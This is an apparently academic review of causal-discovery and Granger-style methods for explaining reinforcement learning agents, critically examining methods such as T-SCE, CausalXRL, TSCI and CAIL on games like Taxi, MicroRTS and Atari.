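Lasso's answer includes both "the power-up is gone" and "the player has collected the power-up", near-duplicates that correspond to a single reason in the script. A single Lasso regression would often select only one of them, but the answer is an average over episodes, and Lasso probably chose one in some episodes and the other in others. Lasso and the Granger test list the two features in opposite orders. In the answers with printed coefficients, the reasons after "because" run from the largest coefficient to the smallest, so the two features probably have similar weights.

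Each episode also contains very few of the events that the questions are about. Killer can kill the enemy only once, and it reaches the goal once. If a collision takes up a single row, five-fold cross-validation can't both fit Lasso to the collision and test it on one. Either the rows used for fitting contain no collision, or the rows left out contain none and the fitted effect tends to make the predictions worse. The penalty with the lowest error will then often be one that sets every coefficient to zero. This would explain why Lasso gives only one reason for each collision.

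The Granger test has the same shortage. With 14 features and a constant, each VAR equation has 15 coefficients. If the second context lasts for about six rows plus a few margin frames, there are fewer rows than coefficients, and infinitely many sets of coefficients fit equally well. The contexts may be longer, since Rödling and colleagues don't report how many rows each action takes. The Granger test also gives the smallest coefficient for the main cause of both collisions, as we would expect if many episodes failed the 0.05 threshold and counted as zero.

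Some of the disagreement probably comes from T-SCE rather than the graphs. Rödling and colleagues limited all the answers to the same length, which seems to be four reasons and six effects. Lasso and the Granger test already have four reasons for targeting the enemy, so the limit might have cut "the enemy existed" as a fifth. The limit doesn't explain why VARLiNGAM omits the power-up, since its answer has only three reasons.

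T-SCE may also have dropped every reason with a coefficient below 0.01, since that is the smallest coefficient printed anywhere. A reason with a coefficient of 0.010 in one graph and 0.009 in another would then appear in the first answer but not the second, although the graphs are practically identical.

The limit on effects leaves out a real arrow in the same way. The only reason the Granger test finds for hitting the enemy is that the player was targeting it, with a coefficient of 0.04. But Rödling and colleagues' list of the Granger effects of targeting the enemy doesn't include hitting it, presumably because six other effects were larger. One of those six is a lower chance of targeting the coin.

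### What would settle the question?

Rödling and colleagues wanted to demonstrate T-SCE, and they describe the learned graphs as not essential to this. They therefore didn't measure which method was best. Their three example questions can reveal mistakes, but three are too few to show which method is best or how often each one makes mistakes.

The experiment needs to score each method's arrows against the correct ones. The script and the rules of the game determine which arrows should exist, so a researcher could list them and count how many each method finds, how many it misses and how many incorrect ones it adds. The count would have to allow for the one-step lag, which makes stand-ins such as "had not hit the enemy" legitimate predictors.

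It also needs margins of error. There were 500 graphs for each method, so the spread of every coefficient was already available, and reporting it would have shown whether the coin's 0.01 differs reliably from zero. VARLiNGAM also has its own tests. Hyvärinen and colleagues shuffle each series in time to destroy any real influence, then re-estimate the effects. They repeat this many times and accept an effect only if it's larger than nearly all of those from the shuffled data. Another check in LiNGAM builds new series by resampling the residuals, refits the model to each one and counts how often each causal path appears.

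Rödling and colleagues didn't test the explanations on people either, so we don't know whether reading them helps anyone predict Killer's next move. They compared T-SCE with other explanation methods on the invented patients from the Hans example, not on the game.

Rödling and colleagues mention two other scripts for the same game, Coincollector and Optimal, but report results only for Killer. Comparing Killer with Coincollector would have been a useful control and required little extra work. A method should often give "because the coin existed" as a reason for Coincollector's moves and never for Killer's. If it gave this reason equally often for both, the reason would be coming from the game or the fitting procedure, not the agent's policy.

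## What has been found in the logs of trained agents?

We could grade the explanations of Killer because we knew its script. An agent trained by reinforcement learning has no script, but we know the rules of its game, so we can still check the arrows that describe the environment. Milani and colleagues, Yu and colleagues (in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*), and Zhang and colleagues all estimated causal graphs from the logs of trained agents. Milani and colleagues fixed the arrows into the action by hand, and Yu and colleagues left them out. Zhang and colleagues estimated them in four test environments, but none of their printed graphs shows these arrows.

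### Four algorithms and one taxi

In Taxi, a standard test environment, a taxi on a 5 × 5 grid has to pick up a passenger and take them to their destination. Milani and colleagues trained an agent for 5,000 episodes with Sarsa, an algorithm that keeps a table of the expected return of every action in every state. They logged each training step as one record containing the taxi's row and column, the passenger's position, the destination, the action, the reward and the next value of each state feature.

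They ran NOTEARS, DYNOTEARS, DirectLiNGAM and VARLiNGAM on this log. NOTEARS ignores time order, so they treated current and next values as separate columns for it. A threshold removes arrows with small coefficients.

| Algorithm | Threshold | Resulting graph |
|---|---|---|
| DYNOTEARS | 0.01 | Satisfactory, but dependent on very weak arrows |
| DYNOTEARS | 0.1 | Sparse, with many connections gone |
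| DirectLiNGAM, current values only | Not reported | The reward affects the action and the passenger's position |
| DirectLiNGAM, current and next values | Not reported | Same mistake about the reward |
| VARLiNGAM | 0.01 within a step, 0.1 for the next step | Same mistake about the reward, but correctly finds that nothing affects the destination |
| NOTEARS with some arrows set by hand | 0.5 | The graph that Milani and colleagues chose |

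An arrow from the reward to the action reverses the order of events, because the environment gives the reward after the agent has acted. Taxi's logs probably don't give the LiNGAM methods enough information to find the arrow's direction. In the standard version, the state and action determine the reward exactly, so the reward has no independent noise. The columns also use a few whole numbers as codes for places and moves, and a linear equation treats these codes as quantities. Since we know the order of events, the simplest solution is to forbid arrows from the reward to the action.

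The DYNOTEARS graph looks reasonable only at the lower threshold, and Milani and colleagues conclude that such small coefficients would fluctuate from one dataset to another. They don't report running the method on different sets of episodes, which would have shown which arrows are stable.

For NOTEARS, they imposed three conditions while applying the threshold:

- Every state feature affects its own next value, and no future value affects a current one.
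- A dependency that holds at one time step holds at all of them.
- Every state feature affects the action, and the action affects every next-state feature.

Milani and colleagues judged the graph from NOTEARS to be the closest to the truth. But they describe these conditions only for NOTEARS, so the other algorithms apparently ran without them. The comparison therefore doesn't show that NOTEARS is better at discovering causes. They also compared the graphs by eye, without computing a score.

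The last condition is the most serious problem for explaining the agent, because it assumes that the agent responds to every feature, when we want to find out which features it responds to. Milani and colleagues could have checked this assumption, because the standard version of Taxi has only 500 states and Sarsa stores the policy as a table. For example, they could have looked up whether the agent's route to the passenger changes when only the destination changes.

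### Driving west because the destination is in the east

The chosen graph becomes a Bayesian network, in which each feature has a table of probabilities for its values, given the values of its direct causes. Given the current state and an action, the network predicts the most probable next state. The network requires each feature to have a limited number of values. Taxi's features already do, but in CartPole, Milani and colleagues divided each feature into six ranges. In MountainCar, they used five ranges for position and four for velocity.

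To answer a "why" question, the procedure finds the feature that the action is about to change. It gives the feature's causes in the graph as the reason for the action, and the feature's effects and their links to the reward as the purpose.

Two recurrent neural networks then make forecasts from the whole episode so far. The first predicts what will follow from the agent's action, including the final return and the next important action, such as picking up the passenger. The second makes the same predictions for an alternative action. To train the second network, Milani and colleagues made the agent take a different action once and then let it continue as usual. This is an intervention on the action, so a causal interpretation is better justified for the comparison between the two forecasts than for the graph.

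In the main example, the taxi is in the north-east corner, the passenger in the south-west and the destination in the south-east. The agent drives west. According to the explanation, it does so "since the Destination is South-East", to change its column and influence the passenger's position. It can then pick up the passenger and finish with a return of 3.75.

The stated reason is wrong, or at least very misleading. The taxi drives west because the passenger is there, and a good route to the passenger doesn't depend on the destination, which lies the other way. The procedure selected the destination as the reason because the graph has an arrow from it to the taxi's column. That arrow may describe the second half of the trip, when the taxi heads for the destination, but the same graph applies to both halves.

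The forecast for the alternative looks wrong too. The answer given to "Why not go south?" is that going south would reduce the return to 0.73. In standard Taxi, the agent loses one point per step and earns 20 for a delivery. Both routes reach the passenger in eight moves, and the full trip earns 4 points either way if the agent keeps to a shortest route, so the correct answer is that going south would have been just as good.

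In the CartPole example, the pole is leaning slightly right and moving right when the agent pushes the cart left, which makes the pole move right faster. The answer is that this is desirable, but it includes no reason. The forecast returns are 100.034 for going left and 100.025 for going right. Both exceed the maximum return of 100, since the agent earns one point per step and Milani and colleagues ended every episode after 100 steps. The difference between the forecasts is far too small to explain the choice.

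Milani and colleagues asked 30 students with technical backgrounds to rate several types of explanation of the taxi agent's behaviour on a scale of 1 to 5. For "why" questions, the new explanations scored significantly higher than those from an action influence model on all seven qualities, including completeness and trustworthiness. For "why not" questions, they scored significantly higher on only three.

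These ratings are poor evidence that the explanations are correct. In the study's printed example, the passenger is one square north of the taxi and the destination is in the south-west, but the explanation for moving north begins with the destination. Yet 93.3% of the participants agreed that the "why not" explanation was accurate. The study didn't ask them to predict what the taxi would do in a new situation.

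### What does 99.88% accuracy measure?

Milani and colleagues tested their networks' predictions on 100 new episodes in each environment. They compared the results with earlier methods, the best of which, from *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, used decision trees trained to imitate the policy.

| Environment | Training method | Published accuracy of the network | Accuracy on the action alone | Best earlier decision tree |
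|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | Sarsa | 99.88% | 99.4% | 86.19% |
| CartPole | Policy gradient | 78.13% | 76.7% | 97.10% |
| MountainCar | Deep Q-network | 93.03% | 85.9% | 88.66% |

The published figures match the average accuracy over the action and all the next-state features. In Taxi, for example, the network predicted every next-state feature perfectly. But the decision trees predicted the action, so it is fairer to compare the last two columns. By that comparison, the tree is more accurate than the network in MountainCar.

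Even the 99.4% in Taxi is not evidence that the algorithm found the right causes. Because every state feature has an arrow into the action, the network predicts the action by looking up which one the agent took most often in that state. With 500 states and 5,000 episodes, this mostly reproduces the agent's own table, and a person could get the same result without causal discovery.

The lookup works less well in CartPole because the agent may push left at one end of a range and right at the other. Milani and colleagues suggest using more ranges, which would slow predictions. More ranges would make the copy more accurate, but the arrows into the action would still be assumptions.

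### Chains of effects

Yu and colleagues model how the environment responds to actions. For each current feature and each next-state feature, they test whether the two are still related when the action and all the other current features are held constant. If so, they draw an arrow. They test the effect of the action in the same way. This resembles a conditional Granger test at a lag of one, but does not assume linear effects. They assume that, given the current state and action, the next values are independent of one another, so there are no arrows between features at the same time step.

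Holding the other features constant also deals with correlations that the policy itself creates, such as between an agent's money and what it builds.

Yu and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the causal graph has the same arrows whichever policy produced the log, so we can't infer from it which policy the agent follows.

The test for the action's effects only works if the agent sometimes takes different actions in the same state. Otherwise, the action doesn't vary once the state is held constant, and the test can't detect its effects. Yu and colleagues avoided this problem for a trained agent in LunarLander, a task about landing a small rocket, by adding noise to the policy while recording 150,000 steps.

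One graph covers all actions, but different actions involve different features. Barracks matter for building marines, for instance, but not for building workers. Neural networks therefore learn an attention weight for each feature:

αᵢ = exp(kᵢ · q) / (1 + Σₘ exp(kₘ · q)).

Here q is a list of numbers calculated from the action, kᵢ is a list learned for feature i, and the sum covers all the state features with an arrow to the outcome. The procedure drops an arrow for the current action if its weight is below a threshold. Since q depends only on the action, the weights for building marines stay the same throughout the game. The weights also don't measure the size of an effect, because the network multiplies each one by a separate contribution from the feature, which can be large even when the weight is small.

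To explain an action, the procedure simulates several steps with the model and the policy. It then keeps every path that runs from the starting state through features the action affects to a reward.

The main example comes from Build-Marine, a small StarCraft II task in which the agent earns a point for every marine. The original game has hundreds of variables, too many for the tests, so Yu and colleagues reduced them to six: workers, marines, barracks, supply depots, money and time. The short explanation for why the agent builds supply depots is that this will raise the number of marines from 0 to 6, four steps later.

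This overstates what we know. The agent already had seven depots, and it needed only one to build barracks. The number of depots also limits how many marines the agent can have, but the explanation doesn't show that it needed the new depots to build its six marines. Yu and colleagues define a contrastive explanation that simulates an alternative action and reports the difference, which could settle this, but they don't give one for this example.

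#### Accuracy and missing arrows

To measure accuracy, Yu and colleagues built an artificial environment with five state features, four actions and known equations. It is full of misleading correlations. One feature, for example, rises over time alongside a clock, although neither affects the other. They compared three ways of finding which features matter under each action:

| Method | Accuracy |
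|---|---|
| Causal graph and attention | 99.3% |
| Separate causal discovery for each action | 97.0% |
| Attention alone | 90.0% |

The equations contain 26 of the 100 possible arrows (five causes times five effects for each of four actions). If the score counts each possible arrow once, a method that found no arrows would score 74%. The result is still good, but it comes from a small environment designed for the test, and Yu and colleagues don't report a similar score for the games.

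Attention alone also failed in Build-Marine. It gave game time a weight of about 0.78 in determining the number of supply depots, because the agent keeps adding depots as the game goes on. The independence tests removed the arrow from game time to the number of depots.

The learned graphs also missed real causal effects. For example, the Build-Marine graph has no arrow from workers to money, although workers collect the minerals that provide it. Yu and colleagues explain that the agent hadn't tried building enough workers for the effect to show up in the log.

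In LunarLander, the tests found no causes for whether the rocket comes to rest. Yu and colleagues again attribute this to a lack of evidence in the log, but they also conclude that resting isn't important to the agent's policy. That conclusion doesn't follow, because the environment rewards the agent for coming to rest, and a missing arrow in a model of the environment doesn't show what the agent learned to pursue.

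#### The cost of a sparse graph

A sparse graph, which has few arrows, is easier to read, but each prediction uses less information. Yu and colleagues prove that, with well-trained equations, removing arrows can't make the predictions better on average. To measure the effect in practice, they trained agents partly on experience simulated by the causal model and compared them with agents that used models without a sparse graph. Their learning curves were very close in CartPole, Build-Marine and two versions of LunarLander.

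They argue that the same model can therefore train the agent and explain it. They used the same threshold for both in Build-Marine, but for the version of LunarLander in their explanation, they used 0.05 for the graph and 0.4 for training. According to their theorem, a smaller threshold gives a sparser graph, although they write the opposite in one sentence of the paper. The graph in the explanation was therefore probably sparser than the one whose effect on training they measured.

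A more recent method, ExplainableSCM, explains agents with a structural causal model and also models the environment. da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduce it in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the wider field. They report that its explanations are 82% more stable and that its predictions of the environment's dynamics are near-perfect. Neither result shows that the explanations give the agent's real reasons, since an explanation can be wrong in the same way every time.

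### From unit counts to strategy

Zhang and colleagues developed CausalXRL mainly for games in which a player controls many units at once. In MicroRTS, where their features are unit counts, the trained agent controls the blue side and a competition-winning bot controls the red side. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Replay episodes of the trained agent and keep only the rows in which at least one feature has changed.
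2. Calculate how much each feature changes from one remaining row to the next.
3. For each pair of features, predict the change in one from the current value of the other and the remaining features. The model is BART (Bayesian additive regression trees), which adds up many small decision trees and gives a range of plausible predictions.
4. Estimate the effect as f(1, x) − f(0, x), where f is the model's prediction and x holds the remaining features. For a standardised count, this compares a value one standard deviation above the average with the average.
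5. Draw an arrow if the middle 95% of the estimated effects is entirely above or entirely below zero.

This produces a global graph. The program produces a local graph by applying the same models to a single moment and giving each arrow a strength.

The regression in step 3 leaves out the current value of the feature whose change it predicts, which can create false arrows. Suppose each red Heavy, a strong combat unit, has a 10% chance of dying before the next row, whatever blue does, and blue always keeps as many Ranged units as red has Heavies. The expected change in red Heavies is −0.1 times their current number. If that number is left out, the regression gives blue's Ranged units a coefficient of −0.1, although they have no effect on the losses. Yu and colleagues avoid this mistake by holding every other current feature constant, including the current value of the outcome.

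Zhang and colleagues assume that no confounder is missing, on the grounds that their features include all the relevant state variables. This is hard to accept for MicroRTS, because the graph uses only counts, while the full state has 27 values for each of 256 squares, including the position and health of every unit. If red's army approaches blue's base, blue may build more fighters and red may lose more units, but the counts don't record how close the armies are. They do include elapsed time as a feature, which should remove false arrows between things that happen at the same stage of the game.

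We can also check the graph against the game's rules. Zhang and colleagues repeated their analysis with 90%, 95% and 99% intervals. Moving from 90% to 95% removed five arrows, including those from blue bases to blue workers and from red barracks to red Heavies. Both are real, because bases produce workers and barracks produce Heavies. Moving to 99% removed three more, including the two arrows by which blue's Heavies and Ranged units each reduce the other. In their main example of a local graph, Zhang and colleagues use these two arrows to argue that the agent faces a trade-off between the two units.

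Zhang and colleagues tested another arrow in that example with an intervention. The graph suggested that more blue Heavies would reduce the number of red Heavies. When they simulated an increase in blue Heavies, a blue Heavy went on to destroy a red one. This single result is encouraging, but it doesn't show how large the effect is or whether it would occur in most games.

### Does the graph help to predict the action?

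To test whether the graphs reflect the agent's behaviour, Zhang and colleagues recorded 200 episodes in each of four environments. This time the features included the action as well as the state. They predicted the action from its causes in the local graph and compared the results with those of a linear model and a decision tree that used all the state features. They also compared how long their method and two older discovery algorithms, PC and FCI, took to build each global graph.

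| Environment | Features | Linear model | Decision tree | CausalXRL | PC | FCI | CausalXRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| | | *accuracy* | *accuracy* | *accuracy* | *seconds* | *seconds* | *seconds* |
| CartPole | 4 | 88.5% | 94.1% | 91.4% | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 81.3% | 85.1% | 88.7% | 12.6 | 5.1 | 0.3 |
| PongDuel | 12 | 81.5% | 88.3% | 90.2% | 23.2 | 8.7 | 0.5 |
| MicroRTS-Lite | 14 | 75.3% | 80.3% | 86.0% | 20.9 | 7.4 | 0.5 |

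CausalXRL did worse than the decision tree in CartPole and better in the other three environments, with the largest gain in MicroRTS-Lite. But the gains may not come from the causal graph, because BART combines many trees and we would expect it to beat a single tree on many tasks anyway. The evaluation should also have compared CausalXRL with BART using all the state features and no graph.

To predict the action, Zhang and colleagues trained a BART model for each of its causes, using that cause together with features that the global graph does *not* identify as causes. They then averaged the predictions, giving more weight to causes with stronger arrows. A high score therefore doesn't show that the causes alone are enough to predict the action, which was one of their two criteria for a faithful graph. They also tested only on steps where the local graph gave the action at least one cause,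 so the scores leave out steps where the method gave no explanation.

The run times don't show which algorithm finds the right graph. PC and FCI are slow partly because they search through many sets of features to hold constant, and FCI also solves a harder problem because it allows for hidden confounders. CausalXRL avoids this search by fitting one model for each pair. Yu and colleagues also run only one test for each pair, so the comparison with PC and FCI doesn't show that CausalXRL is faster than their method. With 14 features, CausalXRL needs up to 182 models, so half a second would leave less than three milliseconds for each. That is so fast for BART that the reported time may not include fitting the models.

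Zhang and colleagues describe their graphs as simplified models of the agent's behaviour in the recorded episodes, not as attempts to "recover the agent's internal reasoning or neural computations". Two agents that always acted alike in those episodes would get the same graph, even if one had learned to respond to the enemy's barracks and the other to something that always appears with them.

### Eight experienced players

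Zhang and colleagues also asked eight experienced players of real-time strategy games to predict what would happen next in MicroRTS. Each player answered one question with a local causal graph and a different question without one. All eight answers with the graph were correct, compared with four of the eight without it.

Zhang and colleagues say the study was too small for statistical conclusions. Even if we treat the 16 answers as independent, a difference this large in either direction would occur by chance about 8% of the time. The conditions also differed in more than the graph. Players could look back at earlier states only when they didn't have the graph, and they could then also see SHAP values, which estimate how much each feature contributes to a prediction.

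The questions may have favoured the graph as well. One question was which type of blue unit would be affected first if red built more Heavies. A player with the graph could look for an arrow from red Heavies to a blue unit, so a correct answer may show only that the player could read the graph.

The players rated the local graphs between 4 and 4.75 out of 5 on measures of explanation quality and trust. But one player was confused by the two negative arrows between Heavies and Ranged units until the experimenter explained that they showed a trade-off.

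## Can Granger-style methods explain agents that see images or change strategy?

In every causal graph so far, somebody named the nodes, such as "the enemy exists" or the number of barracks. Many trained agents receive only images, in which nobody has labelled the enemy or the barracks.

Agents that play old video games commonly take four frames of 84 × 84 pixels as input. A linear equation for a single action would have 28,224 weights, and a VAR that also predicted the next frame would have about 200 million. Lasso can handle more weights than rows, so the main obstacle is that each weight belongs to a place on the screen instead of an object. A car at the left edge of the road may be in the middle ten frames later, so no pixel stands for "the car ahead". Conditional Granger tests also tend to miss variables that are near-duplicates, as neighbouring pixels are.

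### Hiding part of the input

Granger's comparison of predictions with and without a candidate cause doesn't require a linear model. Schwab and Karlen (2019), in *CXPlain*, use it to explain the output of any trained model. They run the model on the full input and record its error, then hide feature i and run the same model again. The importance of the feature is the increase in error,

Δεᵢ = ε(without i) − ε(with everything),

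divided by the total increase for all features. If hiding the enemy raises the error from 0.1 to 0.5 and hiding the coin raises it to 0.2, the enemy gets 0.8 and the coin 0.2. Doing this for p features takes p + 1 runs per example, so Schwab and Karlen train a second network to predict the importances directly. They also train several such networks on resampled data, which gives each importance a margin of error.

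They argue that this setting satisfies two assumptions of Granger's method that usually can't be guaranteed: the data contain every relevant variable, and causes come before effects. A deterministic model's output depends only on its inputs, which always come first. The same argument works for an agent's policy, provided anything the agent remembers from earlier steps counts as an input.

Schwab and Karlen hide a feature by replacing it with zero or its average. For images, they suggest hiding blocks of adjacent pixels, since a single pixel rarely matters. *Temporal-Spatial Causal Interpretations for Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2021) argues that fixed blocks don't work over time, because objects move from one block to another.

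### The TSCI model

Shi and colleagues' alternative, the temporal-spatial causal interpretation (TSCI) model, learns which pixels to hide in each frame. They define a set of features as a cause of an agent's actions if the agent chooses better actions with all its information than without those features. The error at each step is

ε = L(a\*, a) + α‖v\* − v‖.

Here a is the agent's action, a\* is the optimal action and L is the distance between them. v is the agent's estimate of its future reward, v\* is the highest achievable value and α is a small weight. Shi and colleagues subtract the error with all the features from the error without the candidates, then add up the differences over the episode, giving later steps less weight. If the total is positive, the candidate set contains at least one cause.

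The optimal action is usually unknown, so the method uses an upper limit on the increase in error that can be calculated without it. By the triangle inequality, hiding some pixels can't increase the error by more than it changes the agent's own action and value estimate. If hiding them changes neither, the pixels aren't causes.

This substitution changes what counts as a cause. Suppose the best steering angle is 0, but a billboard makes the agent steer at 0.3. Hiding the billboard reduces the error from 0.3 to 0, so by the original definition the billboard isn't a cause. But hiding it changes the agent's action by 0.3, so the practical version counts it as one. The practical version is better for explaining behaviour, since we want to know about the billboard whether or not it helps the agent.

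TSCI's network g produces a mask, a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel, and multiplies the image by it. Training minimises

Σₜ γᵗ[L(π(masked), π(full)) + α‖v(masked) − v(full)‖] − βΣₜ‖1 − g‖₁.

The first sum measures how much the mask changes the agent's behaviour, and γ gives later steps less weight. The second rewards the network for hiding pixels, and β sets how much change in behaviour is acceptable in return. As with Lasso, if two objects on the screen give the agent the same information, the mask may keep only one.

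The agents were trained to play Atari games with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Each agent consisted of image-processing layers, a memory and two further layers. Shi and colleagues reused the image-processing layers as the first half of the mask network and trained only the second half, on 10,000 episodes of 64 steps, leaving the agent unchanged.

In the racing game Enduro, the masks kept small regions such as the other cars and hid most of the rest of the image. Cars stood out more in the last two frames than in the two before. This is plausible, because an agent needs at least two positions to work out a car's speed. But Shi and colleagues warn that a region's brightness is only relative and depends on β, so the fainter frames may matter too.

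A mask shows where the relevant pixels are but not how they affect the action. A highlighted car could have made the agent brake or accelerate, so a mask can't supply the "because" and "although" that T-SCE gets from the signs of its coefficients. It also can't highlight a missing object on a black background, because multiplying a black pixel by any mask value leaves it black. If an agent moves into a lane because the lane is empty, the mask may not show that reason.

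### How good are the masks?

Shi and colleagues compared TSCI with three methods that produce saliency maps, images that highlight the pixels most relevant to a model's output. One calculates how sensitive the output is to each pixel, another blurs parts of the image and measures the change, and SARFA looks for changes specific to the chosen action. They then trained policies that could see only the pixels selected by each method. The table gives the average return over five training runs:

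| Game | TSCI | SARFA | Blurring | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enduro | 2,903 | 2,369 | 1,741 | 819 |
| Seaquest | 2,517 | 2,085 | 1,830 | 836 |

The pixels TSCI selected were clearly the most useful for playing the game. But the policies trained on the selected pixels may have learned to use them differently from the original agent, so we can't tell from the scores which pixels the original agent used. The comparison also lacks a policy that sees the whole screen, and Shi and colleagues don't report how much the returns varied between runs.

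In a second, more relevant comparison, Shi and colleagues trained the same mask network with CXPlain's objective and with one from imitation learning, which treats matching the agent's action as a classification problem. Both objectives use separate time steps instead of whole episodes. Over seven test episodes, the original agent scored at least as well with any of the three masks as with the full image. TSCI's masks kept the agent's actions and value estimates closest to those without a mask, but one of the error measures favoured TSCI because it was almost the same as TSCI's training objective.

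They also hid parts of chosen frames without changing the agent. Hiding parts of any one of the three older frames had little effect on the agent's score, while hiding parts of the newest lowered it more. The score nearly collapsed when they hid parts of the last three frames or all four, but not when they hid parts of only the three older ones. These results match what the masks showed about which frames matter most.

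### Is this still a Granger test?

In an ordinary Granger test, the researcher fits two predictors to a log without running the agent. TSCI intervenes on the trained agent's input by altering the image, then records the agent's response. It keeps only Granger's comparison with and without the candidate cause.

The difference matters when two features carry the same information, like the player's colour and the power-up in CoinRunner. A conditional Granger test misses both because the regression is refitted without one feature and can use the other instead, but a trained policy isn't refitted when a feature is hidden. If the policy relies only on the colour, only hiding the colour changes its actions. If it can use either feature, the researcher has to hide both at once to see an effect.

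Setting the input from outside also removes confounding, as long as the choice of what to hide doesn't depend on the image. TSCI's masks do depend on it, because the mask network takes the whole frame as input. The network could hide an enemy and dim another object in a way that happens to produce the same action. The error would then be low even though the agent normally responds to the enemy.

The intervention changes only the network's input. Blacking out a car in the image doesn't remove it from the road, and the agent may never have seen a black patch during training. The method also needs access to the agent, while a Granger test needs only the agent's log.

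### Neural networks instead of a VAR

When the features do have names, neural networks can replace the linear equations of a VAR and still produce a graph. Tank, Shojaie and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Granger Causality for Nonlinear Time Series*, train a separate network to predict each feature from the past of all of them, because the hidden layers of a shared network would mix the influences on different features. A group penalty can set all the weights leading from one input feature into a network to zero. That feature then can't affect the prediction, so the graph has no arrow from it to the predicted feature. A feature with non-zero weights may still have no effect, because its influences can cancel out in later layers. *Exploring Neural Granger Causality with xLSTMs* (2025) adds that penalties of this kind tend to leave small weights instead of zeros, so the researcher has to choose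 a cut-off. Tank and colleagues avoid this with an optimisation method that produces exact zeros.

Networks like these could learn the rule "attack if exactly one of two switches is on", which a linear VAR can't. Tank and colleagues tested theirs on a simulated climate model with a known graph. They measured the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen real arrow ranks above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 0.5. With 1,000 time steps, their simpler network scored 0.99 on a mildly chaotic version and 0.92 on a more chaotic one.

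### A graph that changes with the situation

A single graph can't describe an agent whose reasons change during an episode. Dhami and Kersting dealt with this by cutting Killer's log into contexts by hand. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Imitation Learning with Dynamic Causal Relations*, instead train a model called CAIL to choose a graph at every step. CAIL is an imitator, an agent that learns to copy recorded decisions by an expert. It has three parts:

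1. The discovery module stores several graph templates and blends them into one graph for the current step.
2. The encoding module passes information between features along the arrows of that graph.
3. The prediction module chooses the action from the result.

To choose a graph, the discovery module summarises the states so far as a list of numbers zₜ and describes each template i by another list uᵢ. The weight of template i is

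αᵢ = exp(zₜ·uᵢ / 0.1) / Σⱼ exp(zₜ·uⱼ / 0.1).

Dividing the scores by 0.1 puts most of the weight on the highest-scoring template. If three templates have scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, their weights are 0.88, 0.12 and 0.001. Without the division, they would be 0.43, 0.35 and 0.21.

CAIL trains all three parts together. Like Granger's method, it keeps an arrow if the arrow improves the predictions, here by enough to outweigh a sparsity penalty. Because it predicts the current action from the current state, CAIL can find the arrow from state to action within a time step, which a test at a lag of one misses. It also predicts the next state, which helps it find arrows between state features.

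Two of CAIL's design choices limit what its graphs can show. The prediction module receives the previous action directly, so a habit of repeating actions can affect the choice without appearing as an arrow. CAIL also forbids loops in each template, even though its arrows between state features run from one step to the next. If the enemy's position affects the player's health and the player's health affects where the enemy moves, a template can't contain both arrows, whereas DYNOTEARS would allow them.

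#### Results on known graphs

Zhao and colleagues tested CAIL on simulated oscillators that influence one another's rhythm. They labelled some oscillators as state features and the rest as actions, so this tests the recovery of a graph but involves no game or reward. In half of the datasets, the true graph switched between three versions. For SRU and DYNOTEARS, which can't handle switching, Zhao and colleagues revealed which version applied at each moment. The table gives the AUROC for 5, 10 and 50 oscillators:

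| Method | Fixed, 5 | Fixed, 10 | Fixed, 50 | Switching, 5 | Switching, 10 | Switching, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAIL | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| ACD, one neural model for many graphs | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| SRU, a neural Granger method | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| DYNOTEARS | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Tank and colleagues' simpler network | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.49 | – | – | – |

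CAIL was the best method throughout, but the true graphs had no loops, which suits its design. With 50 oscillators and switching graphs, it ranked a false arrow above a real one 28% of the time. Tank and colleagues' network did no better than guessing, although it scored 0.99 on the climate model. Success on one simulated system is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on another, or on an agent.

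CAIL is also sensitive to its settings. With 10 oscillators and a fixed graph, adding a third layer to the encoding module reduced its score from 0.98 to 0.59. A researcher studying a real agent could miss such a failure because they have no true graph to check the results against.

#### Whose reasons are they?

The graph hardly affected how well CAIL copied the expert. In three maze tasks, it correctly predicted 88% to 90% of the expert's actions, within 0.3 percentage points of the same network without a graph. For hospital patients with sepsis, both versions correctly predicted about 98% of treatment decisions.

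The hospital graphs contained strong arrows from severe liver disease to the antibiotics meropenem and tobramycin, which doctors said are typical for severe sepsis. This is reassuring, but the expert's true reasons are unknown, so Zhao and colleagues couldn't score these graphs. They didn't report any graphs for the mazes.

Even a perfect graph would explain CAIL, not the expert it copies. Zhao and colleagues say they are looking for the causes of the imitator's predictions, not causal relations in the real world. A researcher could train CAIL to copy an existing reinforcement learning agent, but the copy might take the same actions for different reasons.

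The choice of template also needs an explanation. Zhao and colleagues fixed the number of templates at three and grouped similar time steps in advance, then trained CAIL to follow those groups. As with T-SCE's contexts, an agent may take an action because it switched templates, and no arrow in the graph explains the switch. A person can at least read T-SCE's rule for switching, whereas CAIL chooses the template with a neural network that takes in the whole history.

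### Explaining the training instead of an action

Two related methods look for causes in the log of an agent that is still learning. Many reinforcement learning agents store their past steps and train on them repeatedly, a technique called experience replay. Wang, Du and colleagues (2024), in *CIER*, and Wang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *ERCI*, try to find out which past behaviour affected the reward so that the agent can replay it more often. Both methods work as follows:

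1. Arrange the actions of each training episode as a time series.
2. Cut the series into segments with a clustering algorithm, then group similar segments. One group might be "change to the left lane".
3. Describe each episode by a row of ones and zeros that records which kinds of segment it contains, together with its total reward.
4. Estimate a causal graph with GFCI, an algorithm that allows for hidden confounders and marks the arrows it can't determine.
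5. Estimate how strongly each kind of segment affects the reward, and replay the steps from influential segments more often.

In ERCI, the strength of a path is the product of the strengths of its arrows, and the total effect is the sum over all paths. Suppose the arrow from changing lane to accelerating has a strength of 0.5, the arrow from accelerating to the reward has a strength of 0.4, and a direct arrow from changing lane to the reward has a strength of 0.1. The total effect of changing lane on the reward is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.3.

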